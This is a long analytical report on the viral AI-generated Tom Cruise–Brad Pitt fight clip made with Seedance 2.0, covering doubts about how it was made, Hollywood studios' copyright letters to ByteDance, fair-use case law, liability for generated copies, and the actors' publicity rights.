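Text prompts don't usually produce this kind of consistency. Each generation starts from new random noise, so running the same two lines again should produce two men fighting on a roof, but with different blows. Repeated choreography suggests that something fixed the movement. A single piece of stunt footage would do that, and footage from several angles would also explain the changes of camera angle.

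But the fixed element could have been Robinson's own clip. He could have made the first fight from two lines of text, uploaded it as a reference, and asked for the same fight with dialogue. He could also have used Seedance's editing tools to replace one of the fighters, perhaps with one of the zombie ninjas that The National (2026) mentions in the later clips. Some video generators let users reuse the same starting noise, which keeps much of a scene the same when the prompt changes slightly.

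Knowing the order in which Robinson made the clips would help distinguish these possibilities. If the captioned clip came first and the others copied it, the repetition does not undermine his claim, which covered only that clip. If he made several versions before posting any, or if the others share moves with the green-screen footage that the captioned clip lacks, Peterson's explanation becomes much stronger.

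### Replies and attempts to repeat it

Neither Robinson nor ByteDance appears to have answered Peterson's question in public. The Times article, published after Peterson's post, repeats the two-line account without mentioning the stuntmen. Robinson's silence is weak evidence against that account, since he was already receiving a lot of abuse and had little to gain from another argument. Still, he could easily have settled the question by posting a screenshot of the prompt and its settings.

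No one seems to have published a proper reproduction either. The closest is a demonstration in *ADVANCED CAMERA MOVEMENTS*, a page by Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models and so had an obvious reason to show its best result. The demonstration shows two women fighting in a city at night, over several shots. The company says the video came from three reference images and a text prompt, and doesn't mention a reference video. The prompt is nearly 80 words long and specifies wide shots, close-ups, low-angle circling and wet pavement, so it is much longer than what most people would call two lines.

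A fair test would use the February version of the model, which ByteDance's technical report identifies as doubao-seedance-2-0-260128. The tester would write a two-line prompt for a rooftop fight between two men in black, upload nothing, run it perhaps 50 times and publish every result. The characters could be invented, because the disputed part is the choreography. If several results looked as good as Robinson's, his account would be much easier to believe, though the test couldn't show what he did.

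### What is likely, and what would settle it

No one disputes that Robinson used Seedance 2.0, and the model could generate fight scenes from text. Peterson published a comparison that at least some viewers found convincing, but no one has confirmed where the green-screen footage came from.

It is somewhat more likely than not that a reference video guided the fight. The main evidence is the reported match, and the repeated choreography adds some support. This judgement would change quickly if a careful comparison showed that the two fights shared only stock moves. There is much less evidence for Peterson's more elaborate claim that someone generated each angle separately and joined the shots for marketing.

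The entry for the clip in Robinson's Seedance account, if it still exists, would be the best record, showing the full prompt, any uploaded files, the time and the number of attempts. ByteDance's server logs should contain the same information. An archived copy of Seedance's showcase from before 11 February would also help, because if the green-screen fight was already there, Robinson's clip can't have been its source. The original footage, or the names of the two performers, would show whether real people had fought in front of a camera.

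### Why the answer matters

If Robinson's account is complete, one person replaced two stars, their stunt doubles, a fight choreographer, a camera crew and an effects team with a few words and perhaps a few minutes of computing. That would support Rhett Reese's forecast that one person at a computer could soon make a Hollywood film. If Peterson is right that the stuntmen were real, the most physical part of the work still needed trained people and a studio, and Seedance replaced the faces, clothes and location, which is mainly the work of effects artists. Robinson's remark about seven months of water simulation was also about effects, so that part of his argument would hold either way.

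Stunt performers would have reason to worry even under Peterson's account, because the same footage would have been used for both an anime fight and a fight between two film stars. A company could pay two people for a day's work and reuse their movements in any number of scenes.

A good 15-second clip also doesn't show how much work a complete film takes. In *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, Dean (2026) interviewed Kévin Mendiboure about *Catacombs*, an AI-made short based on an idea he had been unable to film for ten years. It took him 3,229 generations and 242 hours, or about four and a half minutes per generation. That is very little time for one person to make a film set in a ruined Paris, but it is still six full working weeks of writing prompts, judging results and trying again.

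The method matters much less for consent, because neither Cruise nor Pitt took part under either account and the audience saw the same two faces. It does affect who supplied the likenesses. If Robinson typed only the actors' names, the model had already learned their appearance from ByteDance's training data, whereas uploaded photographs would have come from Robinson himself. If real stuntmen were filmed, their consent would also be in question, since they might have agreed to appear in an anime demonstration without expecting their fight to be shown with Cruise's and Pitt's faces.

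## What the studios alleged and how strong their copyright case is

The studios had a good case that Seedance 2.0 was producing unlawful copies of their characters, although ByteDance could have argued that its users were responsible. Their claim that ByteDance broke the law by training the model on their films is less certain, because US judges disagree about when such training is legal. The MPA and five studios made these claims in February 2026, in one public statement and six letters. Their examples were characters and series such as Spider-Man, Darth Vader and *Star Trek*. None of these appears in the Cruise–Pitt clip, which is a weak example of copyright infringement even though it first alarmed Hollywood.

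### The statement and the six letters

Rivkin made the first demand on Thursday 12 February. *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (Mann, 2026) quoted him accusing Seedance of "unauthorised use of US copyrighted works on a massive scale" within a single day. He also objected that ByteDance had launched the service without meaningful safeguards, and told the company to stop infringing immediately. He named no films or characters. TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist* presented his statement as a response to the Cruise–Pitt fight.

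The letters were more specific:

| Date | Sender and signatory | Addressee | Works or characters at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Disney (David Singer, outside attorney) | John Rogovin, ByteDance's global general counsel | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu ("Baby Yoda"), Peter Griffin |
| 14 February | Paramount Skydance (Gabriel Miller, head of intellectual property) | Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive | *South Park*, *Star Trek*, *The Godfather*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Dora the Explorer*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender* |
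| 17 February | Warner Bros. (Wayne Smith, executive vice-president for legal affairs) | John Rogovin | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones*, *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings* |
| 17 February | Netflix (Mindy LeMoine, director of litigation) | ByteDance | *Stranger Things*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton*, *KPop Demon Hunters* |
| 18 February | Sony Pictures (Jill Ratner, general counsel) | ByteDance | *Breaking Bad*, the *Spider-Verse* films |
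| 20 February | MPA | John Rogovin | Characters from several members' works |

Disney accused ByteDance of training Seedance on its works without paying, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which was based on a copy of the letter. Singer wrote that the service came with a "pirated library" of Disney characters, "as if Disney's coveted intellectual property were free public domain clip art", and called this a "virtual smash-and-grab". He also accused ByteDance of reproducing and distributing the characters and of making derivative works (new works based on existing ones). US law reserves all three acts for the copyright owner. Disney wanted ByteDance to add safeguards to stop users from generating its characters.

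Paramount's complaint covered Seedream, ByteDance's image generator, as well as Seedance. TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models* reported that the studio objected to both the training and the results. Miller called the results "often indistinguishable, both visually and audibly" from Paramount's originals, and invoked trademark and unfair-competition law as well as copyright. According to Resonate's *Stealing Isn’t Innovation* (2026), he demanded that ByteDance ensure its models neither used nor created Paramount content in future, and that it remove all infringing content from its platforms and systems.

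Warner Bros. mainly blamed ByteDance for the alleged infringement. Smith wrote that users were "merely building on the foundation of infringement already laid by ByteDance", which had made a "deliberate design choice" to release Seedance with Warner's characters already in it. He accused Rogovin, formerly Warner's own general counsel, of infringing "the very same properties you spent many years protecting". Warner asked for safeguards, and asked why ByteDance had not included them at launch if it could add them so quickly. Smith still hoped to settle the matter "business to business", according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*.

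Netflix was the first studio to threaten a lawsuit directly. LeMoine described Seedance as a "high-speed piracy engine" and gave ByteDance a few days to reply. TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’* lists four demands: stop generating the material, remove what was already online, identify every infringement and cut off third parties' access. Netflix also wanted its works removed from the training data, according to Variety India's *Netflix calls ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 A ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*.

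Sony made the same demand about training data the next day. According to ANI's *Sony Pictures Joins Protest Against Seedance 2.0*, Ratner concluded from the lack of visible safeguards that the infringement was wilful. ByteDance had already promised to strengthen its safeguards, and Ratner replied that Sony would not tolerate "delayed or half-baked measures" (TheWrap, *Sony Joins Hollywood’s Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance*).

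The MPA's letter of 20 February was its first cease-and-desist to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* reported that the association wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing what it had done. The MPA also demanded that ByteDance stop training on the studios' works, according to Particle.news' *MPA Sets Feb. 27 Deadline as Studios Escalate Fight*. It rejected ByteDance's description of unauthorised use "by users". In a passage quoted in Davies' *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, the MPA argued that infringement was a "feature, not a bug", because ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works and released it without safeguards.

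Axios listed five studios that had written their own letters, and Universal was not among them. Universal was already suing two other AI companies over similar conduct.

### Why the Cruise–Pitt clip is a weak example

Copyright does not cover an actor's face, so the studios would have needed to find something in the clip that it does cover, such as a fictional character. In a 2015 case about the Batmobile, the federal appeals court for California and other western states set three conditions for protecting a character. It must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive. Darth Vader easily meets all three, but a man in black clothes who looks like Tom Cruise does not unless the video makes him recognisable as a particular role, such as Ethan Hunt in *Mission: Impossible*. Robinson's clip has no gadget,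 costume, music or line of dialogue that obviously identifies him as such a role.

The clip could still infringe copyright if it closely followed a fight from an existing film, but none of the studios' reported complaints identifies such a scene. If Peterson was right that the clip copied stunt footage from Seedance's own website, the owner of that footage would have the best copyright claim, and that owner might well be ByteDance.

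The clip is also weak evidence that ByteDance trained on the studios' films, because the model could have learned the actors' faces from interviews and red-carpet footage that the studios don't own.

The studios therefore had good reason to cite many other videos in their letters. Disney and Sony, for example, can compare a clip of Spider-Man with their own films.

### Was it legal to train on the studios' films?

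A studio suing for infringement must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. Ownership of a major film is rarely in doubt. Copying during training is also fairly easy to establish, because engineers have to store a copy of a film before they can train a model on it.

The studios would still need to show which works ByteDance copied, and ByteDance has not published a list. Paramount thought it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained on its property. This is a reasonable inference, since a model could hardly produce an accurate SpongeBob without training on images of him. But the model might have learned from trailers, fan videos and photographs of toys as well as from complete episodes.

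A lawsuit could force the company to reveal its training data. In the studios' case against Midjourney, an American image-generator company, a magistrate judge approved a procedure on 29 September 2026 that both sides had agreed on. Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

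A claim over Seedance's training faces a problem that the Midjourney case does not, because US copyright law generally applies only to copying within the United States. If ByteDance's engineers made all their copies elsewhere, a US judge might dismiss the claim without considering whether the training was fair use. To avoid that, a studio would need evidence that some of the copying happened on American servers, or would have to sue under another country's law.

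If US law did apply, ByteDance would almost certainly claim fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose:** whether the new use has a different purpose from the original or merely replaces it. Judges call a sufficiently different use "transformative". Commercial use counts against the defendant.
- **Nature of the work:** creative works get more protection than factual ones, which favours the studios.
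- **Amount:** copying a whole film counts against the defendant, unless the new purpose requires it.
- **Market effect:** whether the use reduces sales or licence fees that the owner could reasonably expect.

The first and last factors usually decide AI cases. ByteDance could argue that training a model on films to learn how light, bodies and cameras behave is very different from showing the films to an audience. Netflix rejected that defence in advance when LeMoine wrote that fair use does not cover "a competing commercial product, especially one that regurgitates the original" (quoted in Business Insider's *Read Netflix's legal letter to ByteDance over a viral AI video tool*).

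Both arguments have some support in the courts. In July, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three fair use decisions on AI training, one of which an appeals court has since upheld. A fourth dispute, involving OpenAI, was still undecided in early November.

| Case | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (appeal decided September 2026) | Used summaries from the Westlaw legal database to build a competing search tool | Not fair use |
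| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025) | Trained a language model on books and kept a library of pirated copies | Training was fair use, the pirated library was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025) | Trained a language model on books | Fair use, because the authors presented too little evidence of harm |
| *In re OpenAI* (pending) | Trained language models on books and journalism | No decision on fair use yet |

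The *Ross* decision carries the most authority. It is the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* noted. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thought companies such as OpenAI should take it as a warning. Madigan was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

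But the case is quite different from a dispute over Seedance. Ross's tool found existing legal material and did not generate anything new. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the summaries the tool learned from were not very creative and that Ross was competing directly with Thomson Reuters. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The ruling binds only the federal courts in a few eastern states, and the studios have brought their AI cases in California, where judges can choose whether to follow it.

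Some of the differences help the studios. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), a commentary from a group that favours broad fair use, argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection is serious for a one-sentence summary of a court decision, but it would not help a defendant who copied *Star Trek*.

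The two 2025 decisions look better for ByteDance, but mainly on the question of training. *AI Trends for 2026*, a February 2026 forecast by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described a developing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative". The plaintiffs in *Bartz*, however, did not claim that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their books, and Judge William Alsup remarked that such copies would have made it a different case. The studios' letters gave many examples of such copying by Seedance.

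In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Meta won because the plaintiffs barely argued this point. A studio with a large legal department probably wouldn't make the same mistake. It would still need evidence of lost sales, and it is not obvious that a 15-second clip of Darth Vader reduces demand for *Star Wars*.

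ByteDance may also be vulnerable on piracy. If its engineers took films from pirate sites, the studios could make a claim like the one in *Bartz* without winning the argument about training. In that case, Alsup found Anthropic's training lawful but objected to its pirated library, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. That sum is better understood as the price of downloading pirated books, though Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, called it a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed works. Disney's phrase "pirated library" doesn't establish that ByteDance used pirated copies, because Singer was describing the characters that Seedance could produce.

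The OpenAI cases may give a clearer answer on whether training is fair use. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article by a trade association of technology companies, argues that it is and calls the cases the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question. Copyright Alliance (2026) asked the judge to reject that defence, arguing that training is not transformative and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a company. According to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the law was still unsettled as of 5 November. A decision about text would also leave room for argument about video.

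The studios' training claim was plausible but risky. They would have had to prove what ByteDance copied and where, and then defeat a fair use defense, which judges could reasonably decide either way.

### Disney's deal with OpenAI

In December 2025, Disney agreed to license characters to OpenAI for the Sora video service and ChatGPT's image tools. The licence did not cover the actors who play or voice those characters. Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and planned to show selected Sora videos on its streaming service, Disney+.

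The partnership was short-lived. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and Disney dropped the planned investment.

Deals like this matter because of the fourth fair use factor. If AI companies normally pay for films and characters, a company that uses them without paying deprives the owner of a fee. Copyright Alliance made this argument in the OpenAI cases, telling the judge that a robust market for training licences already exists.

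The argument can become circular. An owner could charge for almost any use, so if every unpaid fee counted as harm, no use would be fair. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, the federal appeals court in New York dealt with this by counting only lost fees in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

Judges disagree on whether lost fees for training licences count against fair use. The trial judge in *Ross* took account of a potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees. Mills described the *Ross* appeal as establishing that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad, because the case concerned a company that copied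 a direct competitor.

The Disney deal is better evidence of a market for generated characters than of a market for training data, since its main purpose was to let Sora users make videos of Disney's characters. It is also poor evidence of a price, because Disney would have been investing in OpenAI while licensing its characters to the company, which makes it hard to tell what the licence alone was worth. The deal's collapse makes it even less useful as evidence, although it doesn't show that nobody else would pay.

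The argument about Seedance's outputs is simpler. Disney had been about to offer fans an authorised way to make short videos of its characters, and ByteDance released an unauthorised one two months later.

### Who is liable for the copies Seedance produces?

The studios' case is strongest on Seedance's videos, because a judge can compare a generated Grogu with the original without knowing anything about the training data. The studios would need to show that the video is substantially similar to protected parts of their work. It is legal to use a general idea, such as a space knight with a glowing sword, but combining Darth Vader's helmet, cape and breathing would normally be copying.

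The copyright claim is weaker for some of the examples. LeMoine objected to videos that copied the "Lady in Silver" gown worn by Sophie Baek in *Bridgerton*, but US copyright law gives clothing only limited protection because clothes are useful objects. The gown therefore helps Netflix more by identifying the character than as a work in its own right.

Fair use would protect some of these videos. A parody of *Game of Thrones* has a good chance of qualifying, but a straightforward new ending is an unauthorised sequel. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* made this defence harder for commercial uses that serve much the same purpose as the original. A fan who posts a joke for free would also have a stronger defence than a company that charges for each second of video.

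ByteDance's best defence is probably that its users made the copies. In many US courts, a person is directly liable only for actively causing the copying. When a customer uses a shop's photocopier, the customer makes the copy, not the shop, and Robinson's description of typing two lines and pressing a button fits that comparison fairly well. But a photocopier needs an original, whereas Seedance can produce Darth Vader without the user supplying one. Warner and the MPA relied on this difference when they wrote that users were not the real cause. The comparison helps ByteDance more if the user uploads a clip from *Star Wars* and asks the model to imitate it.

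The studios are already making the same argument against Midjourney. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, in the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. In one of their examples, a user types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" and gets a picture of the character, according to Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney &amp; Universal against Midjourney*. The studios also allege that Midjourney's model can produce a protected character from a simple prompt that doesn't name it, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*. If this is true, it is hard to argue that only the user is responsible.

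A company can also be liable for helping users infringe, known as contributory infringement. The Supreme Court made this much harder to prove in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared pirated music. A company must now intend the infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that intent can be shown only by proving that the company actively encouraged infringement through specific acts or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

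Seedance has lawful uses, such as making advertisements and original films, so the studios would need evidence that ByteDance encouraged infringement. ByteDance's failure to install safeguards, which the studios mentioned in almost every letter, would probably not be enough. Netflix made a more useful claim when LeMoine wrote that ByteDance had promoted *Bridgerton* material on its own social media accounts, including @BytePlusGlobal, with the #Bridgerton tag. A few posts may not prove that ByteDance planned to profit from infringement, but they are specific acts by the company itself.

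In July 2026 Midjourney cited *Cox* when it asked the judge to reject the studios' contributory claim, following a successful motion by OpenAI, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) reported. Midjourney argued that there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied in August that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins, it will still face the claim that it made the copies itself.

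The third possibility is vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can control the infringement and profits directly from it, even without intent. Loeb &amp; Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) describes a decision in which a judge, applying *Cox*, still recognised vicarious liability alongside contributory infringement. The theory fits Seedance well because ByteDance runs the model on servers it controls, can refuse a prompt before generating anything, and charges for the result. An internet provider has much less control over what its customers do.

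The closest parallel to a case against ByteDance is the lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed in September 2025 against MiniMax, another Chinese company. MiniMax advertised its Hailuo video service as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* suggested that this slogan could hurt MiniMax, because the Supreme Court has distinguished neutral tools from those that companies promote for infringement. In 1984 the court ruled for Sony, whose video recorder had many lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company that had sought users looking for pirated music.

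### Would ByteDance have had to obey a US court?

Andres Guadamuz, a copyright lawyer, doubted that a US judgment would have much effect. He wrote that ByteDance no longer had a known presence in the United States, so it could ignore a lawsuit and let the studios win by default. The studios would then have to enforce the judgment through a court in a country where ByteDance has assets. Chinese courts have generally been unwilling to enforce US copyright claims, and the penalties they impose tend to be small. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* summarises this argument.

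ByteDance has stronger American connections than Guadamuz allowed for, though he was right that collecting money in China would be difficult. The MPA sent its letter to a ByteDance office in Culver City, California, according to Particle.news. ByteDance had given up control of TikTok's US business in January 2026 but kept just under 20% of the joint venture that took it over. A court could order the seizure of shares or payments that belong to ByteDance, but the studios would first have to show which ByteDance company owned them and which was responsible for Seedance.

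Damages might have been a smaller threat to ByteDance than losing access to American customers. The maximum award for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work, which is why Disney and Sony both used the word "willful". A thousand videos copied from one film count as one work. If the studios had proved wilful infringement of 1,000 works, the maximum would have been $150 million, or about 0.03% of ByteDance's reported value of $480 billion. An order to keep Seedance out of CapCut in the United States could have cost ByteDance much more over time.

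ByteDance did care about that market. Its August agreement with the MPA covered AI models offered through TikTok, the American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, another ByteDance creative app, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). ByteDance would have had less reason to sign if it had planned to ignore American courts.

No major studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance, despite Netflix's threat of "immediate litigation". *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, reported no notable lawsuits as of 6 March, and the August agreement made one less likely. The studios may still have thought their case was strong. Disney had already obtained changes from the chatbot company Character.AI by sending a letter, and Google removed dozens of videos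 of Disney characters after receiving one. A lawsuit against ByteDance would have taken years and might have produced an unfavourable ruling on training that every other AI company could use.

Japan's government opened an investigation into possible infringement involving anime characters, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). Users had been making videos such as one of Luffy from *One Piece* fighting Goku from *Dragon Ball*. Japanese companies own those characters, so the Hollywood letters did nothing to protect them.

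## Whether the use of Cruise's and Pitt's likenesses was lawful

Robinson probably did not break California law by posting the Cruise–Pitt clip, because he gave it away and American courts usually protect fictional scenes about famous people. The actors would still have had an arguable case, since the clip copies their faces closely and depends on their fame. Tennessee's law posed a greater risk to him. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would have covered the clip directly if it had been in force.

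### How the two actors responded

RTÉ found no evidence of permission to use the two actors' images or voices. Neither man appears to have publicly commented on the clip, sued over it or sent a legal demand.

Pitt and Cruise have both talked about AI in general. In August 2026 Pitt suggested that it could help mid-budget films by making visual effects more accessible, but he worried about body scanning and who owns an actor's digital likeness (Rediff, *Hollywood Star Brad Pitt Weighs In On AI's Impact On Filmmaking*, 2026). Asked whether AI could replicate one of his performances, he said it would depend on the person directing the technology (Deccan Chronicle, *Brad Pitt Says AI Could Help Get More Mid-Budget Films Made*, 2026). Asked about AI at a London event on 21 September, Cruise said "There is nothing like human", though he accepted that AI was coming to filmmaking (Loving, *Tom Cruise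 Weighs AI's Inevitability With Human-Made Art*, 2026).

Pitt has responded to an AI impersonation before. In January 2025, his spokesperson condemned scammers who had used AI-generated images of him to take $850,000 from a French woman, as Fortune (2025) reported. That case had an obvious victim, and his spokesperson could warn other fans. But a public complaint about Robinson's joke might mainly have brought it more viewers.

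The actors' silence isn't consent, and they still have time to sue. California generally allows two years for a right-of-publicity claim and one year for defamation, so the first deadline falls around 11 February 2027. But if they lost, they might have to pay Robinson's legal fees.

### Where the right of publicity comes from

The right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name and likeness, grew out of privacy law. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without asking her. The state legislature responded the next year by banning the unauthorised use of a person's name or picture for advertising or trade.

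The phrase "right of publicity" comes from *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a dispute between chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players. The judges recognised that famous people have a commercial interest in their image, which they can license, and that this interest is different from wanting privacy.

There is still no general federal right to control the use of one's likeness. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the state laws as a patchwork, and their differences matter a lot for a free video.

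### What California requires

Robinson lives in Los Angeles, so California is the most natural place to sue him. The state has two versions of the right. Under the common law, which judges developed case by case, an actor must prove four things:

- the defendant used the actor's identity
- the use was to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise"
- the actor did not consent
- the use caused some injury

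The statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, is narrower. It applies when someone knowingly uses a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on or in products, or to advertise or sell something. A successful plaintiff gets the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus any profits from the use.

The questions of identity and consent are easy to settle. Almost everyone recognised the two men, and courts have accepted that even a drawing can be a likeness if people can readily identify the person in it.

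A claim under the statute would be weakest on commercial use. Robinson did not charge for the video or attach it to a product. X pays some users a share of its advertising revenue, but there are no reports that he earned anything from the post. The claim would be stronger if he had used the clip to sell his services as a director, or if ByteDance had paid him to demonstrate its model.

The common law is more favourable to the actors because the advantage gained from using a likeness need not be financial. Robinson received worldwide attention, which is useful to a working director. The actors would still have to show an injury, and could point to the fee they would normally charge for a fight scene, but a judge might doubt that a free 15-second joke deprived either man of paid work.

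In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the federal appeals court covering California decided that "voice" in section 3344 means the person's actual voice, so the statute did not cover a car advertisement in which Ford had hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler. Midler won instead under the common law, which protects a distinctive and widely known voice against deliberate imitation to sell a product. An AI voice falls somewhere between an actual voice and an imitation, since software produces it but may have learned it from recordings of the real person. The question of voice affects only the Epstein version.

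### Could the actors sue X or ByteDance?

X would be hard to sue in California. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a rapper complained that Facebook ran advertisements beside pages that other people had made about him. A state appeals court held that running those advertisements did not by itself mean Facebook had used his identity.

X could also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The law has an exception for intellectual property, but appeals courts disagree about whether it covers state publicity rights. The federal appeals court for California limits the exception to federal rights, which protects X. The court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states took the opposite view in 2021, when it let a television presenter sue Facebook over a dating advertisement containing her photograph.

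ByteDance is a more plausible defendant than X because its model generated the faces and it charges for the service. The actors could argue that their likenesses are "in" the product, since Seedance 2.0 can apparently reproduce them on request. ByteDance would reply that it sells a general tool and that Robinson chose whom to depict.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* gives the actors some legal support. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed two voice actors to pursue claims against Lovo, a company they accused of selling AI clones of their voices. But Lovo allegedly offered each clone as a ready-made voice, whereas nobody has reported a "Tom Cruise" option in Seedance. The actors would have a much stronger case if ByteDance used the clip in an advertisement.

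### How New York and Tennessee differ

New York has no common-law right of publicity for living people, so the actors would have to sue under its statute. The statute covers names, portraits, pictures and voices, but only when they are used in advertising or trade. New York courts have long treated fiction and satire as outside those categories, even when the publisher makes money. Robinson would therefore be safer in New York than in California.

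Tennessee changed its law in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, partly in response to AI copies of singers. Someone can be liable for making another person's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the other person had not authorised it. This provision does not separately require advertising or sale, and "voice" expressly includes a simulation. Robinson's post seems to fit the provision well.

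He would still have two good arguments. First, the act exempts satire, parody and commentary to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. Second, a Tennessee court would need more than the video's availability in Tennessee to hear a case against a Los Angeles resident.

The ELVIS Act also covers tools, but only those whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. Seedance has many other uses, so ByteDance would probably not be liable under that provision.

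### Does free expression protect the clip?

The Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), which also involved about 15 seconds of video. A television station filmed Hugo Zacchini being fired from a cannon and broadcast his entire act. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from his claim. The comparison helps Cruise and Pitt less than it seems to, because Zacchini had a real performance that people paid to see, while Robinson invented a fight that neither actor had performed.

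California courts usually ask whether a work is transformative, meaning that it adds enough new expression to be more than a celebrity's likeness. The test comes from *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), in which an artist sold T-shirts with a realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. He lost because the drawing was skilful but conventional, and its value came mainly from the comedians' fame. Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half worm.

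The actors' best precedent is *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011). Activision had made a video game in which realistic digital versions of the rock band No Doubt performed songs. A California appeals court ruled that this use was not transformative, because the figures were exact copies doing what had made the band famous. The clip similarly shows Cruise, who is famous for action scenes, fighting Pitt, who starred in *Fight Club*. Their plain black clothes and the nondescript setting add little to the likenesses.

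If Robinson's caption is true, it weakens his position further, since the fewer decisions he made, the harder it is to identify his own creative contribution. This objection is limited because judges examine the finished work rather than the hours spent on it, and choosing two ageing stars for an absurd fight is itself a creative decision.

Robinson's best precedent is *de Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018). Olivia de Havilland sued over a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her without her permission. The appeals court rejected her claim, emphasising that real people cannot veto how storytellers portray them. If a studio can make money from an unauthorised portrayal, it would be odd to give less protection to a director who posts one for free.

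In de Havilland's case, however, a human actor played her, and nobody could have mistaken Zeta-Jones for de Havilland. Cruise and Pitt could argue that a photorealistic copy takes their performance, which is what they sell. No appeals court appears to have decided whether that difference matters for a free fictional video made with AI.

Parody is a weaker defence for the main clip. Robinson called the clip a dumb joke, but the fight doesn't obviously mock either actor. There is a reasonable argument for treating the clip as commentary, because the caption mocks predictions about Hollywood's future and the video arguably proves its point only by using the faces of two of the industry's biggest stars.

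The free-expression defence would probably succeed. *Comedy III* and *No Doubt* involved products for sale (merchandise and a game, respectively), and judges have been much more protective of stories about famous people. The result would be less predictable if someone sold a whole film starring the same two replicas.

### The invented dialogue about Epstein

The second video raises different questions because it attributes words and a crime to real people. The fake Pitt calls Epstein "a good man", and the fake Cruise admits having him killed. New York's chief medical examiner ruled Epstein's death a suicide.

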